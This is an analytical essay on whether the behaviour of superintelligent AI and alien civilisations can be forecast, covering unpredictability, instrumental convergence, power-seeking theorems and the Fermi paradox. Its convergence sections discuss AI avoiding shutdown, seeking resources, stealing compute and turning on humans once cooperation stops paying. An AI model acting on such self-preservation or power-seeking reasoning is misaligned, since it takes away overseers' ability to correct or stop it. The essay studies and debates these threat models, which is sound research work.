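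In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that smarter AIs are likewise harder to predict in detail, but that it is easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

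The Stockfish argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can say nothing about superior minds. But we know Stockfish is trying to win because its programmers designed it to. If we don't know a system's goal, we can conclude from the argument only that the system will probably achieve it, whether that is good or terrible for us. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of human extinction therefore needs a separate argument about what superintelligent systems would want.

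### Whether we could know the goal

Learning a system's goals may be the hardest part of predicting what it will do. Most AI safety researchers work on the *alignment problem*, the problem of building AI systems whose values match ours. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more fundamental problem, because we can't know that a system shares our values without knowing what kinds of results it will tend to bring about.

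They call it fallacious to reply that we need to know only the system's goal. In support of this reply, one could point out that nobody has to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, to know that the move will help it win. They consider three things one could mean by a system's goal.

- The goal might just be a summary of what the system does, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case, they argue, we must already be able to predict the behaviour in order to know the goal.
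- The goal might be something the system learned in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers think it wants to solve mazes, but when they let it out and it finds some red paint, it starts painting the ground, because what it learned to like was red ground.
- Engineers might write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this would solve the problem, but they call it a "technological fantasy" because the most promising AI systems are not built that way.

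The first of these arguments is too hasty. We can summarise how rabbits behaved last year and use the summary to predict how they will behave this year without circularity, as long as the new situation is similar enough. The robot with the paint is a better example because it shows how this method fails in new situations. A superintelligence would put itself and us in many new situations, so a good record in testing might not be enough to predict its behaviour. How much researchers can find out about learned goals is an empirical question that they can study in present systems.

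Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask whether the prediction problem could be impossible to solve. They discuss a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that uses the halting problem. Alan Turing and others showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose an AI runs any program it is given and starts hurting people if the program stops. A perfect safety checker for all AI systems would have to determine whether this AI will hurt people, which would require solving the halting problem, so no such checker is possible.

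Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same kind of proof shows there is no general method for checking whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet we have reliable calculators. Engineers only need a method that works for the programs they build.

One argument against certain prediction starts from the assumption that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a system would decide to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know its decision in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so on this argument no such procedure exists.

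They admit that this does not work for probabilities. One of them can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that he won't have ice cream for dinner, and a superintelligence might know itself at least as well. So the argument rules out a guarantee of safety but not a good estimate. They try to cast doubt on estimates too with the "good regulator theorem", a 1970 result that they take to mean that anything controlling a system must have the same structure as the system. A controller for a dangerous AI might then be as complex and dangerous as the AI itself. But Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorem as applying only to the simplest of the *optimal* regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal, as when a thermostat keeps a house warm without a model of the people who open the windows.

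At the end of their essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to give a probability of catastrophe because we can't predict how minds more capable than ours would behave. But they also think their argument makes catastrophe more likely, because alignment research will achieve less if nobody can predict the systems. This makes catastrophe more likely only if unaligned systems would tend to be dangerous, and knowing that requires predicting something about how they behave.

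### Options we cannot describe

A chess player can at least list her opponent's legal moves, but outside chess, a more capable agent may have options that the forecaster has never thought of and could not understand. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects superintelligent AI to have such options. He can't give an example, since anything he came up with would be something a human had thought of. Instead, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

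In one of his scenarios, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals next to the ants and spear them. Some ants get eaten in the process. The ants could not have predicted this, and the humans couldn't explain it to them, because ants can't understand what an anteater farm is. In another scenario, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus starts killing the ants, the humans lead infected ants away from the colonies, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

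Yudkowsky gives the example of a person in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand the idea of running river water over the house's surfaces, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. He would still notice that the room was cold if the air conditioner were running.

We can't predict an agent's methods if we lack the right concepts, but we can often still describe the results in our own terms. An ant that could think in sentences couldn't predict that humans would farm anteaters, but it could predict that a lot of ants would get eaten. It is therefore risky to reassure people by listing the ways an AI might harm them and explaining how to stop each one, because the list can contain only methods that somebody has thought of. Anyone who says that no harm will come by any method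 needs a reason that covers the methods nobody has thought of, such as a good reason to believe that the AI doesn't want to harm us and won't do so by accident.

Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat smarter than the best human experts, rather than as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. We could then still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He doubts this and finds it more realistic that AI could be vastly superior to us in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and worse in others. In that case, anyone judging a forecast would have to ask how large the gap in ability is in the area it covers.

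### Whether humans can understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with ants. According to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, and that an AI would be one too. The notes to *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, a podcast interview with him, conclude that there is no categorical difference between us and any alien species or superintelligent AI. If Deutsch is right, the comparison fails because the only threshold that matters is the ability to explain things, which humans have and ants lack.

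Critics have questioned whether all humans are universal explainers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Deutsch that between 21% and 24% of Americans in a literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driver's licence. He asked whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that if there are things humans cannot think of, we would not notice that anything was missing.

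Even if Deutsch is right and we could eventually understand whatever a superintelligence did, given its explanation and enough time and memory, predicting its actions would be much harder than understanding them afterwards. After an evening of analysis, a grandmaster can often work out why Stockfish made a move that she would never have found during a game.

Karl Popper, whom Deutsch follows, gave another reason to expect surprises. He argued that we cannot predict now what we will discover later, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean already having made it. This is very close to Vinge's principle, but it doesn't require one mind to be more intelligent than another. It applies to any agent that will learn things the forecaster doesn't know. So aliens or AI could still have options that we don't understand yet, even if Deutsch can show that none are permanently beyond our understanding.

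### Limits on what intelligence can do

Other critics accept that a superintelligence might be hard to predict but question whether it would always get what it wanted. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits the abilities of any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the classic example. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for that time of year.

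Better measurements help only a little. If errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Quantum physics also rules out perfectly precise measurements. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole.

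Heninger and Johnson are right that some things would be impossible for any superintelligence, and we can forecast that it won't do them without knowing its motives. But an agent doesn't always need long-range predictions to get what it wants. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's weather because she adjusts her course as she goes. Heninger and Johnson also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable, and a superintelligence might be better than us at finding those patterns. Chaos doesn't make the superintelligence easier for us to predict either, because we can't foresee how it will respond to a storm that nobody could foresee.

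The programmer Maciej Ceglowski argues in *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, that a big enough gap in intelligence may prevent the cleverer mind from understanding the simpler one, just as we don't know how to think like a cat. He says Stephen Hawking could have understood everything about cats and still not have got his own cat into a carrier if it didn't want to go. Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped him, and the cat would have had a decent chance of resisting. Ceglowski also describes how Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

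These are fair objections to treating intelligence as a magic power. They are reasons to lower s in the chess formula, the probability that an agent gets the result it wants. But people regularly get cats into carriers with food, a towel and some practice, and they decide where most pet cats live and whether they have kittens. Hawking also had difficulty because he couldn't use his hands. Ceglowski anticipated this reply and said that an AI would start in the same position, on a server and having to talk people into things. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2016, because companies routinely give AI agents access to the internet and let them run programs.

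His examples also don't show that the weaker party can predict the stronger one. For example, the cat that escapes the carrier still doesn't know where its owner was taking it.

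## Predicting behaviour when the goals are unknown

If a friend is flying abroad and won't tell you where, you can still predict that she will pack her passport and some way to pay for things, because almost any trip requires them. Some researchers forecast a superintelligence's behaviour the same way. They don't know what its ultimate goals will be, so they ask what would be useful to it whatever those goals were.

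### From almost any goal to survival and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the two claims behind this method in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could want almost anything. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could be extremely skilled in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

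The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. You might call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well without understanding them.

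The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom warns that it doesn't show how easy any of them would be to build. It therefore counters the claim that a superintelligence couldn't want anything silly or cruel, but it can't be used to predict what one would want.

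The predictions come from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals would share some instrumental goals. Bostrom derives self-preservation by the same reasoning as in Russell's coffee example, that an agent can often do more for its goal later if it still exists. This reasoning applies only if the goal extends into the future, and it doesn't imply that the agent would protect any particular body. A program that can copy itself might let one computer be destroyed as long as a copy with the same goals kept running elsewhere.

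An agent would seek resources, the argument goes, because advanced technology could let it turn matter and energy into whatever its goal required, such as computers, factories or defences. Even a modest goal might not limit how much it used. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check achieves less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

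Bostrom adds better technology, greater intelligence and preserving the agent's present terminal goals to the list. He credits Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea in 2008. Omohundro called such goals "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The qualification matters because it means engineers might be able to counteract them.

Philosophers still dispute some items on the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the item about preserving goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the one it dropped. That seems right after the change, but an agent that can see the change coming still has the old goal and may have a reason to prevent the change.

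### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a version of convergence for simple artificial worlds. The philosopher David Thorstad explains their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) before criticising the conclusions people draw from it.

In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a certain reward whenever it is there. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 represents how much the agent cares about later rewards, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state s as:

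Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent collects starting from s and always choosing as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent already has it. E means an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. So a state has a lot of power if an agent with an unknown goal could expect to do well from there.

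Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on. If it stays on, it must go to room A or room B and remain there. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among the three endings. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so staying on is better in four of the six cases. The power of each option is the average, across the six cases, of the best reward the agent can get by choosing it. This is 2 for shutting down and about 2.67 for staying on, because an agent that stays on can pick the better room.

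The theorems extend this to much larger worlds. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those from another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. Under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice. Since shutdown leaves an agent in one state for ever, the best plan under most shufflings is to avoid it.

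This result is about shutdown and doesn't show that agents would take anything from us. Turner and his colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad also points out that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it in order to save the whales.

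For his next objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. Once inside, the agent can move between these states but can never leave. If there are ten such states in the example above, Dreamland contains the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go there.

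If agents would really do that, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent would surely see that all these states are much the same and value them similarly, so we can learn little about what agents value by counting states. As with the half-visible aliens, the result depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the possibilities.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by shuffling its rewards. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two acts produces a hypothetical robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more hypothetical criminals. But none of this makes it more likely that he could have become a criminal, since people don't acquire their values by random shuffling. He thinks that even training that is far from perfect could likewise give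 a superintelligence decent values.

This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, but the dispute is then about what training does. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, told him it wouldn't give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave given a real opportunity.

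### Wanting power and paying for it

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses his own lack of interest in becoming a billionaire to distinguish what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A superintelligence whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible might benefit from better technology if it already had some, but stopping to develop it would delay the milk.

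Thorstad makes a similar point about money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that even an agent that pursues power might pursue only a moderate amount. An argument that such agents would cause human extinction or permanently subjugate humanity has to show that they would pursue power to that extreme.

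One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power with so few drawbacks that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there are few is already assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. This objection is only partly convincing, because greater ability would usually reduce a plan's risk of failure and the time and energy it takes, and most agents would care about at least one of these. But ability doesn't reduce the harm a plan does to other people, which matters to the agent only if it cares about them.

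Gallow considers an agent with random desires to see what follows from rationality alone. He represents its desires by giving a random score to every complete way the world could turn out. If the agent faces a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to survive and the other is to die.

With more options or a series of choices, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose:

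- options that leave less to chance
- options that preserve its desires
- options that give it more choices later

The bias against chance arises because a gamble averages good and bad outcomes, like a plate with a little of everything on it. Such a plate is rarely anyone's favourite. A single dish is more likely to be somebody's favourite, though it is also more likely to be their least favourite. So when there are several options, a random agent's favourite is more likely to be one with a definite result.

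Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Keeping more choices open can coincide with surviving or gaining power in a particular situation, but he warns against treating them as the same. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

Random scores are an odd model of the goals people will give to machines, though. A company that builds an AI agent will probably want it to do a recognisable task, such as selling insurance or finding new drugs, and money and computing power help with both. Convergence could therefore be stronger among the goals engineers would choose than among random ones. It could be weaker if engineers manage to include a strong penalty for taking things from people.

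The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He also considers agents with random goals, and assumes they choose whatever has the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of results, or to give them a wider range of probabilities.

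He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

Survival roughly fits this pattern. A living agent could sit still and let events unfold as if it had died, so surviving adds options and removes none. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. People might attack a machine that was only sitting still but leave a dead one alone, and then the living machine couldn't bring about the same results by doing nothing.

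Most choices also involve giving up some options to get others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. His proof works with as few as three possible outcomes, but it is easy to follow with four.

Whether it is more useful to rule out one option or to make one more likely depends on what you want. Suppose a restaurant picks your dinner by drawing a ticket from a hat, with one ticket for each of four dishes. You can either remove one ticket or add two extra tickets for one dish. If you hate one dish and like the other three equally, removing its ticket guarantees you a dish you like, while adding tickets for a dish you like gives you only a five in six chance of getting one. If you like one dish and hate the others, adding tickets for it raises your chance of getting it to one in two, while removing another dish's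 ticket raises it only to one in three.

Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any result can achieve almost any goal. It is much less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life. A dispute about whether AI will seek power may therefore depend on how far ahead of everyone else its makers expect it to be.

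A more recent paper, *The Veto Variable* (2026), tries to avoid relying on random goals by treating the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. But it has the same difficulty, and concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

### Harvesting or watching

Because of the same gap, two people can start from convergent goals and reach opposite forecasts about aliens. Yudkowsky inferred that aliens who wanted neither to help us nor to hide would have harvested the Solar System. Bostrom's paper shows how one might reach that conclusion. A civilisation that could design a probe able to copy itself from local materials would need to build only one, since the probe and its copies would make the others. Even resources of little value would then be worth collecting. Aliens who cared only about their home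 planet could use the resources of other stars to defend it.

But Bostrom worked this out for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he assumed it spread into a region with no other intelligent life. We can't assume either condition for aliens who visit an inhabited planet. He noted that possible rivals complicate the convergent goals in ways we don't fully understand.

Lane puts the rivals at the centre. He thinks we can know nothing about the terminal goals of an alien civilisation, but that it would want to preserve itself and acquire resources. From there he argues roughly as follows:

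1. A young civilisation could become dangerous quickly, especially if it developed superintelligent AI.
2. Aliens couldn't assess that danger reliably from another star, so they would send probes to inhabited planets.
3. They could make most physical goods more cheaply at home, so the resource most worth acquiring would be information.
4. Both spying and research work better in secret, so the probes would hide.

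Secrecy helps a spy because an opponent who learns that her plans are known can change them, as she could change her next move in rock, paper, scissors. It helps a researcher because a civilisation that discovered its visitors might imitate them and produce less original work. Vinding also gives this second reason when he suggests that aliens might want to learn how young civilisations develop.

Lane doesn't think these watchers would be kind. He thinks they would keep collecting information until the danger from us outweighed the value of the information, and then do whatever removed the threat, which might or might not mean killing everyone. He also says they might not colonise the Galaxy, because colonies are easier for enemies to notice, and distant ones might grow apart and become enemies themselves.

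A small calculation shows how much work the extra assumptions do. Suppose that aliens near Earth decide each year whether to harvest the Solar System now or watch us for another year. Let M be the value of the harvest to them, after subtracting its costs and the risk of attracting rivals. Let r be the fraction of M they lose by getting it a year later, d the expected harm from letting us develop for that year, and I the value of what they would learn. They will keep watching if:

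I > r × M + d

Suppose that M is 1,000, I is 1 and we are no danger to them. If they value the harvest 1% less for each year of delay, they lose 10 by waiting a year, which is more than I, so they harvest at once. If they value it only a millionth less for each year, they lose 0.001 and keep watching. Lane expects very long-lived aliens to be this patient. They couldn't be perfectly patient if they wanted energy, because the Sun radiates some of it away every year.

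The other terms can also reverse the forecast. If harvesting would alert a stronger civilisation, M could be negative. Aliens with no interest in us would then leave the Solar System alone as long as we weren't dangerous. If we became dangerous enough, d would exceed the value of anything they could learn. Yudkowsky's forecast requires M to be large and information about us to be worth little, or the aliens to be impatient. His uncertainty about alien psychology should extend to these quantities, since they depend partly on what the aliens want.

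Aliens who are watching humans out of curiosity have a reason to leave Earth alone, but not obviously Jupiter. They could take apart the outer planets and still have a civilisation to study. To explain why they haven't, Lane and Vinding must also assume that large-scale harvesting would either spoil the study, because we would notice it, or reveal the aliens to somebody they fear.

Lane's argument also requires aliens to value information enough to keep us alive. He points out that aliens who cared only about safety could destroy young civilisations long before they became a threat, and that we still exist although we have never hidden. To support his claim about information, he argues that any advanced society needs knowledge and that even modestly intelligent animals seem to enjoy novelty. That makes some curiosity plausible, but it doesn't show that aliens would value another few centuries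 of human culture more than eliminating the risk from us.

### What convergence leaves open about AI

LeCun and Zador said an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, and Stock thought it would have no reason to compete with us for Earth. Instrumental convergence is a good reply to both. An AI that wanted to prove theorems or explore space could do more of either with more computers and energy, so it would have some reason to acquire them even if it didn't want power for its own sake. Anyone defending these forecasts would have to argue that other reasons would outweigh this one.

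Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying every competitor, partly because a state may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. But states also fear retaliation and profit from trade, and a superintelligence might not need to do either. If those are the main reasons for states' restraint, the comparison gives less reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence.

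We also can't predict an agent's methods from convergence alone, as Bostrom acknowledges. An AI that wanted more computing power could rent it with money it had earned, persuade its owners to buy it, or steal it. Its choice would matter a great deal to us, and would depend on what it cared about and what it could get away with.

One agent's gain in power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings she asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. They can't all have that power once they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep running and an owner who wanted to be able to shut it down couldn't both have the final say.

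An AI could also treat people well only because this serves another goal. Bostrom describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, and which cooperates with humans because cooperation gets it more digits. If it came to expect that destroying us would get it more digits, it would turn on us immediately. The good servants in Stock's forecast could do the same.

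## Forecasts that require every agent to act alike

Many dismissive forecasts make a claim about every agent in a group. "Aliens wouldn't bother to come here" has to be true of every alien civilisation that could make the trip, and "AI will have no reason to harm us" has to be true of every powerful AI system that anyone ever builds. Astronomers have argued for fifty years about claims of this kind, because several popular answers to the Fermi paradox depend on them.

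The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where civilisations could have arisen and our failure to find any sign of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

### One exception could fill the Galaxy

The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Some people had suggested that aliens choose not to come, perhaps because they prefer spiritual contemplation. Hart agreed that this could explain why the inhabitants of a planet circling Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but argued that their descendants a thousand years later might be less spiritual and more interested in travel. Even if they never changed, that wouldn't explain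 why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Alien choice can explain Fact A only if every civilisation in the Galaxy has chosen not to come ever since it became able to travel between stars.

One exception would be enough to defeat such a forecast because it could spread so fast. Hart imagined a species that sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and whose colonies later do the same. Without pauses between voyages, the colonists would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted about as long as a voyage, they would take about twice as long. Both times are tiny fractions of the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Hart therefore argued that an explanation for the absence of aliens on Earth would not be good enough if it worked only 50% or even 90% of the time.

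Let q be the chance that a civilisation stays at home for its whole history, and n the number of civilisations. If they choose independently, then:

P(all stay at home) = q^n

If q is 90%, ten civilisations would all stay at home about 35% of the time, but a hundred would all do so only about once in 38,000 times. Hart considered a galaxy with 10,000 civilisations. For at least an even chance that none of them spread, each one's chance of spreading would have to be at most about one in 14,000.

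The physicist Frank Tipler, who titled a 1981 article *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, made the exception easier to imagine. He proposed self-copying probes like the one in Bostrom's paper, an idea based on John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. In the plan quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, each probe sends copies to the nearest stars until every star in the Galaxy has probes. Nobody has to leave home, and the exception need not be a whole civilisation, since one group with the money to build a single probe would be enough.

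Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. According to an online summary, *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, they thought no wise and cautious civilisation would build such probes, because a mutation might produce machines that wiped out their makers or multiplied without limit. Any civilisation that wants to survive could share this reason, which makes it a better explanation than contemplation. But the explanation still requires every civilisation to be wise and none to find a safeguard it trusts.

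A 2022 editorial, *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate*, mentions one possible safeguard, a limit on copying modelled on the limit to how many times a living cell can divide. Probes with such a limit could still cover the Galaxy. If each probe made two copies, the 37th generation would contain about 137 billion probes, more than one for each of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. But a mutation might disable the limit, and a very cautious civilisation might refuse to take that risk.

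Newman and Sagan also argued in 1981 that a civilisation with no population growth might take 10 billion years to spread, so it might not have got here yet. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) found errors in earlier estimates of the longest time colonisation could take, and put the maximum at less than a billion years.

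### The monocultural fallacy

*The 'Great Silence'* (Brin, 1983) surveyed the existing explanations and proposed a principle of non-exclusiveness, which holds that aliens will behave in many different ways unless something makes them conform. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* uses this principle to reach the same conclusion as Hart, that one civilisation deciding to send out probes would be enough.

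Wright and colleagues call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy", which means taking an explanation that could plausibly apply to one culture of one alien species and applying it to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history. Their examples include the explanations that aliens destroy their climate, refuse to talk to immature species, or lose themselves in computer simulations. It is easier to believe that all civilisations acted alike if only two or three ever arose, but Wright and colleagues point out that this defence concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent aliens are rare.

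Wright and colleagues find the same fallacy in many arguments that growth is unsustainable. One such argument, the "light cage", starts from sound mathematics. A civilisation whose use of resources grows by 1% a year needs an ever larger sphere of space to supply it. When the sphere's radius reaches about 300 light years, its edge would have to move outwards faster than light. Proponents then assume that the civilisation either collapses or agrees to stop growing for good. But the speed of light rules out only growth at a constant percentage rate. A civilisation could keep expanding more slowly, and a voluntary halt would have to bind all its members. Wright and colleagues note that even if one country today stops increasing its energy supply, humanity as a whole may not.

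Brin's principle also shows when a universal claim can be true, because something might make everyone conform. Let c be the chance that some common cause keeps every civilisation at home. Then:

P(all stay at home) = c + (1 − c) × q^n

If there is a 5% chance that a common cause makes every civilisation act alike, the chance that they all act alike is at least 5%, however many there are. If interstellar travel were physically impossible, for example, no civilisation would travel between stars, whatever it wanted. A danger that every advanced civilisation discovers might have nearly the same effect. Anyone who accuses a forecast of the monocultural fallacy therefore has to consider whether the civilisations share a reason to act alike and how many would ignore it, as well as how many civilisations there are.

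Hart's conclusion that we are probably alone in the Galaxy is less secure than his objection to explanations that rely on aliens choosing not to come here. Robert Gray, in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), objects that the argument depends on many speculations. He adds that two hundred years ago people could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs.

One of those speculations is that at least some civilisations would want to expand. Dave Moore (2022), in a review of *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, describes a model by Hanson and three colleagues which implies that we should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever become expansive. A reader of the review objected that this kind of expansion might be peculiar to humans. Another reader replied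 that Hanson assumes nothing about typical aliens, since the expansive ones will dominate the universe even if they are unusual. That is right as long as some exist. But if expansion requires a very rare psychology, the true figure could be below one in 10,000, and nobody can estimate it well from humans alone.

### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 John Ball suggested that aliens have set Earth aside as a kind of wildlife reserve and avoid contact so that life here can develop naturally. Hart used this "zoo hypothesis" as one of his examples. If 10,000 civilisations could reach Earth, all of them would have to avoid contact, and even citizens who wanted to exploit or convert us would have to comply.

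Any alien visitors would also have had to avoid contaminating Earth. Brin points out in *Xenology* that for two billion years the only life here was primitive single-celled organisms. If visitors had been careless with their garbage or latrines during that time, the history of life on Earth would have been different.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that aliens don't have to agree if one civilisation with the right motive can make the others obey. If the first civilisation had a head start of 100 million years, then at Hart's speeds, with pauses, it could have crossed the Galaxy more than 70 times before anyone else learned to travel between stars. It could then have met each later species near its home planet and imposed its rules. Hanson's story about UFOs also relies on enforcement, since his visitors come here to stop us from spreading. Science Frontiers reprints a gentler version from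 Brin's survey, in which an elder culture teaches later species to respect "the hidden potential of life".

This is a good answer to why so many civilisations would behave alike, but Hart also asked why they would never change. The enforcer has to keep its policy for as long as the reserve lasts. A message takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant branches of the same civilisation might come to disagree long before they heard from each other. A machine designed to keep the same goal might do better, especially if Bostrom is right that agents tend to protect their goals. The enforcer would also have to be present almost everywhere without leaving traces we would notice.

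Suppose the first civilisation has a one in ten chance of wanting a reserve, a one in ten chance of being able to enforce it if it wants one, and a one in ten chance of maintaining it until now if it can enforce it. The chance of all three is one in a thousand. These figures are only guesses, but the result no longer shrinks as the number of civilisations grows. Hart also complained that nobody had suggested a scientific way to test the zoo hypothesis. The lack of a test is a reason not to accept the hypothesis as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

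### Why any aliens nearby would be unusual

Vinding's remaining objection to Yudkowsky was that humans would not exist if visitors who wanted to consume the Solar System had arrived long ago. Any aliens near us must therefore be of a kind that leaves inhabited planets alone, however rare that kind may be. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we can observe only situations compatible with our existence.

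Imagine a million planets like the early Earth, 100,000 of which get alien visitors:

- On 99,000 planets, the visitors consume everything.
- On 900 planets, they hide completely.
- On 100 planets, they hide but occasionally show themselves.

Only one visit in a thousand is of the last kind, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss it. People can evolve only on the 900,000 planets without visitors and the 1,000 where the visitors held back. Assume that they evolve on all of these. If people on one of them somehow learned that visitors were present, they would know that their planet was among the 1,000. The visitors occasionally show themselves on 100 of those, so these people should put the chance that their own visitors do so at one in ten.

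Yudkowsky's appeal to the overwhelming majority of possible minds is therefore misleading about how nearby aliens would behave, because most of those minds could not be our neighbours. But the selection effect doesn't make half-visible aliens much more likely to exist. People who don't know whether they have visitors should put the chance of having any at 1,000 in 901,000, or about 0.1%. The chance of half-visible visitors is about 0.01%, almost the same as for a planet chosen at random from the original million. To argue for a much higher chance, Vinding would need a reason to think that more visitors hold back or that more planets get visitors.

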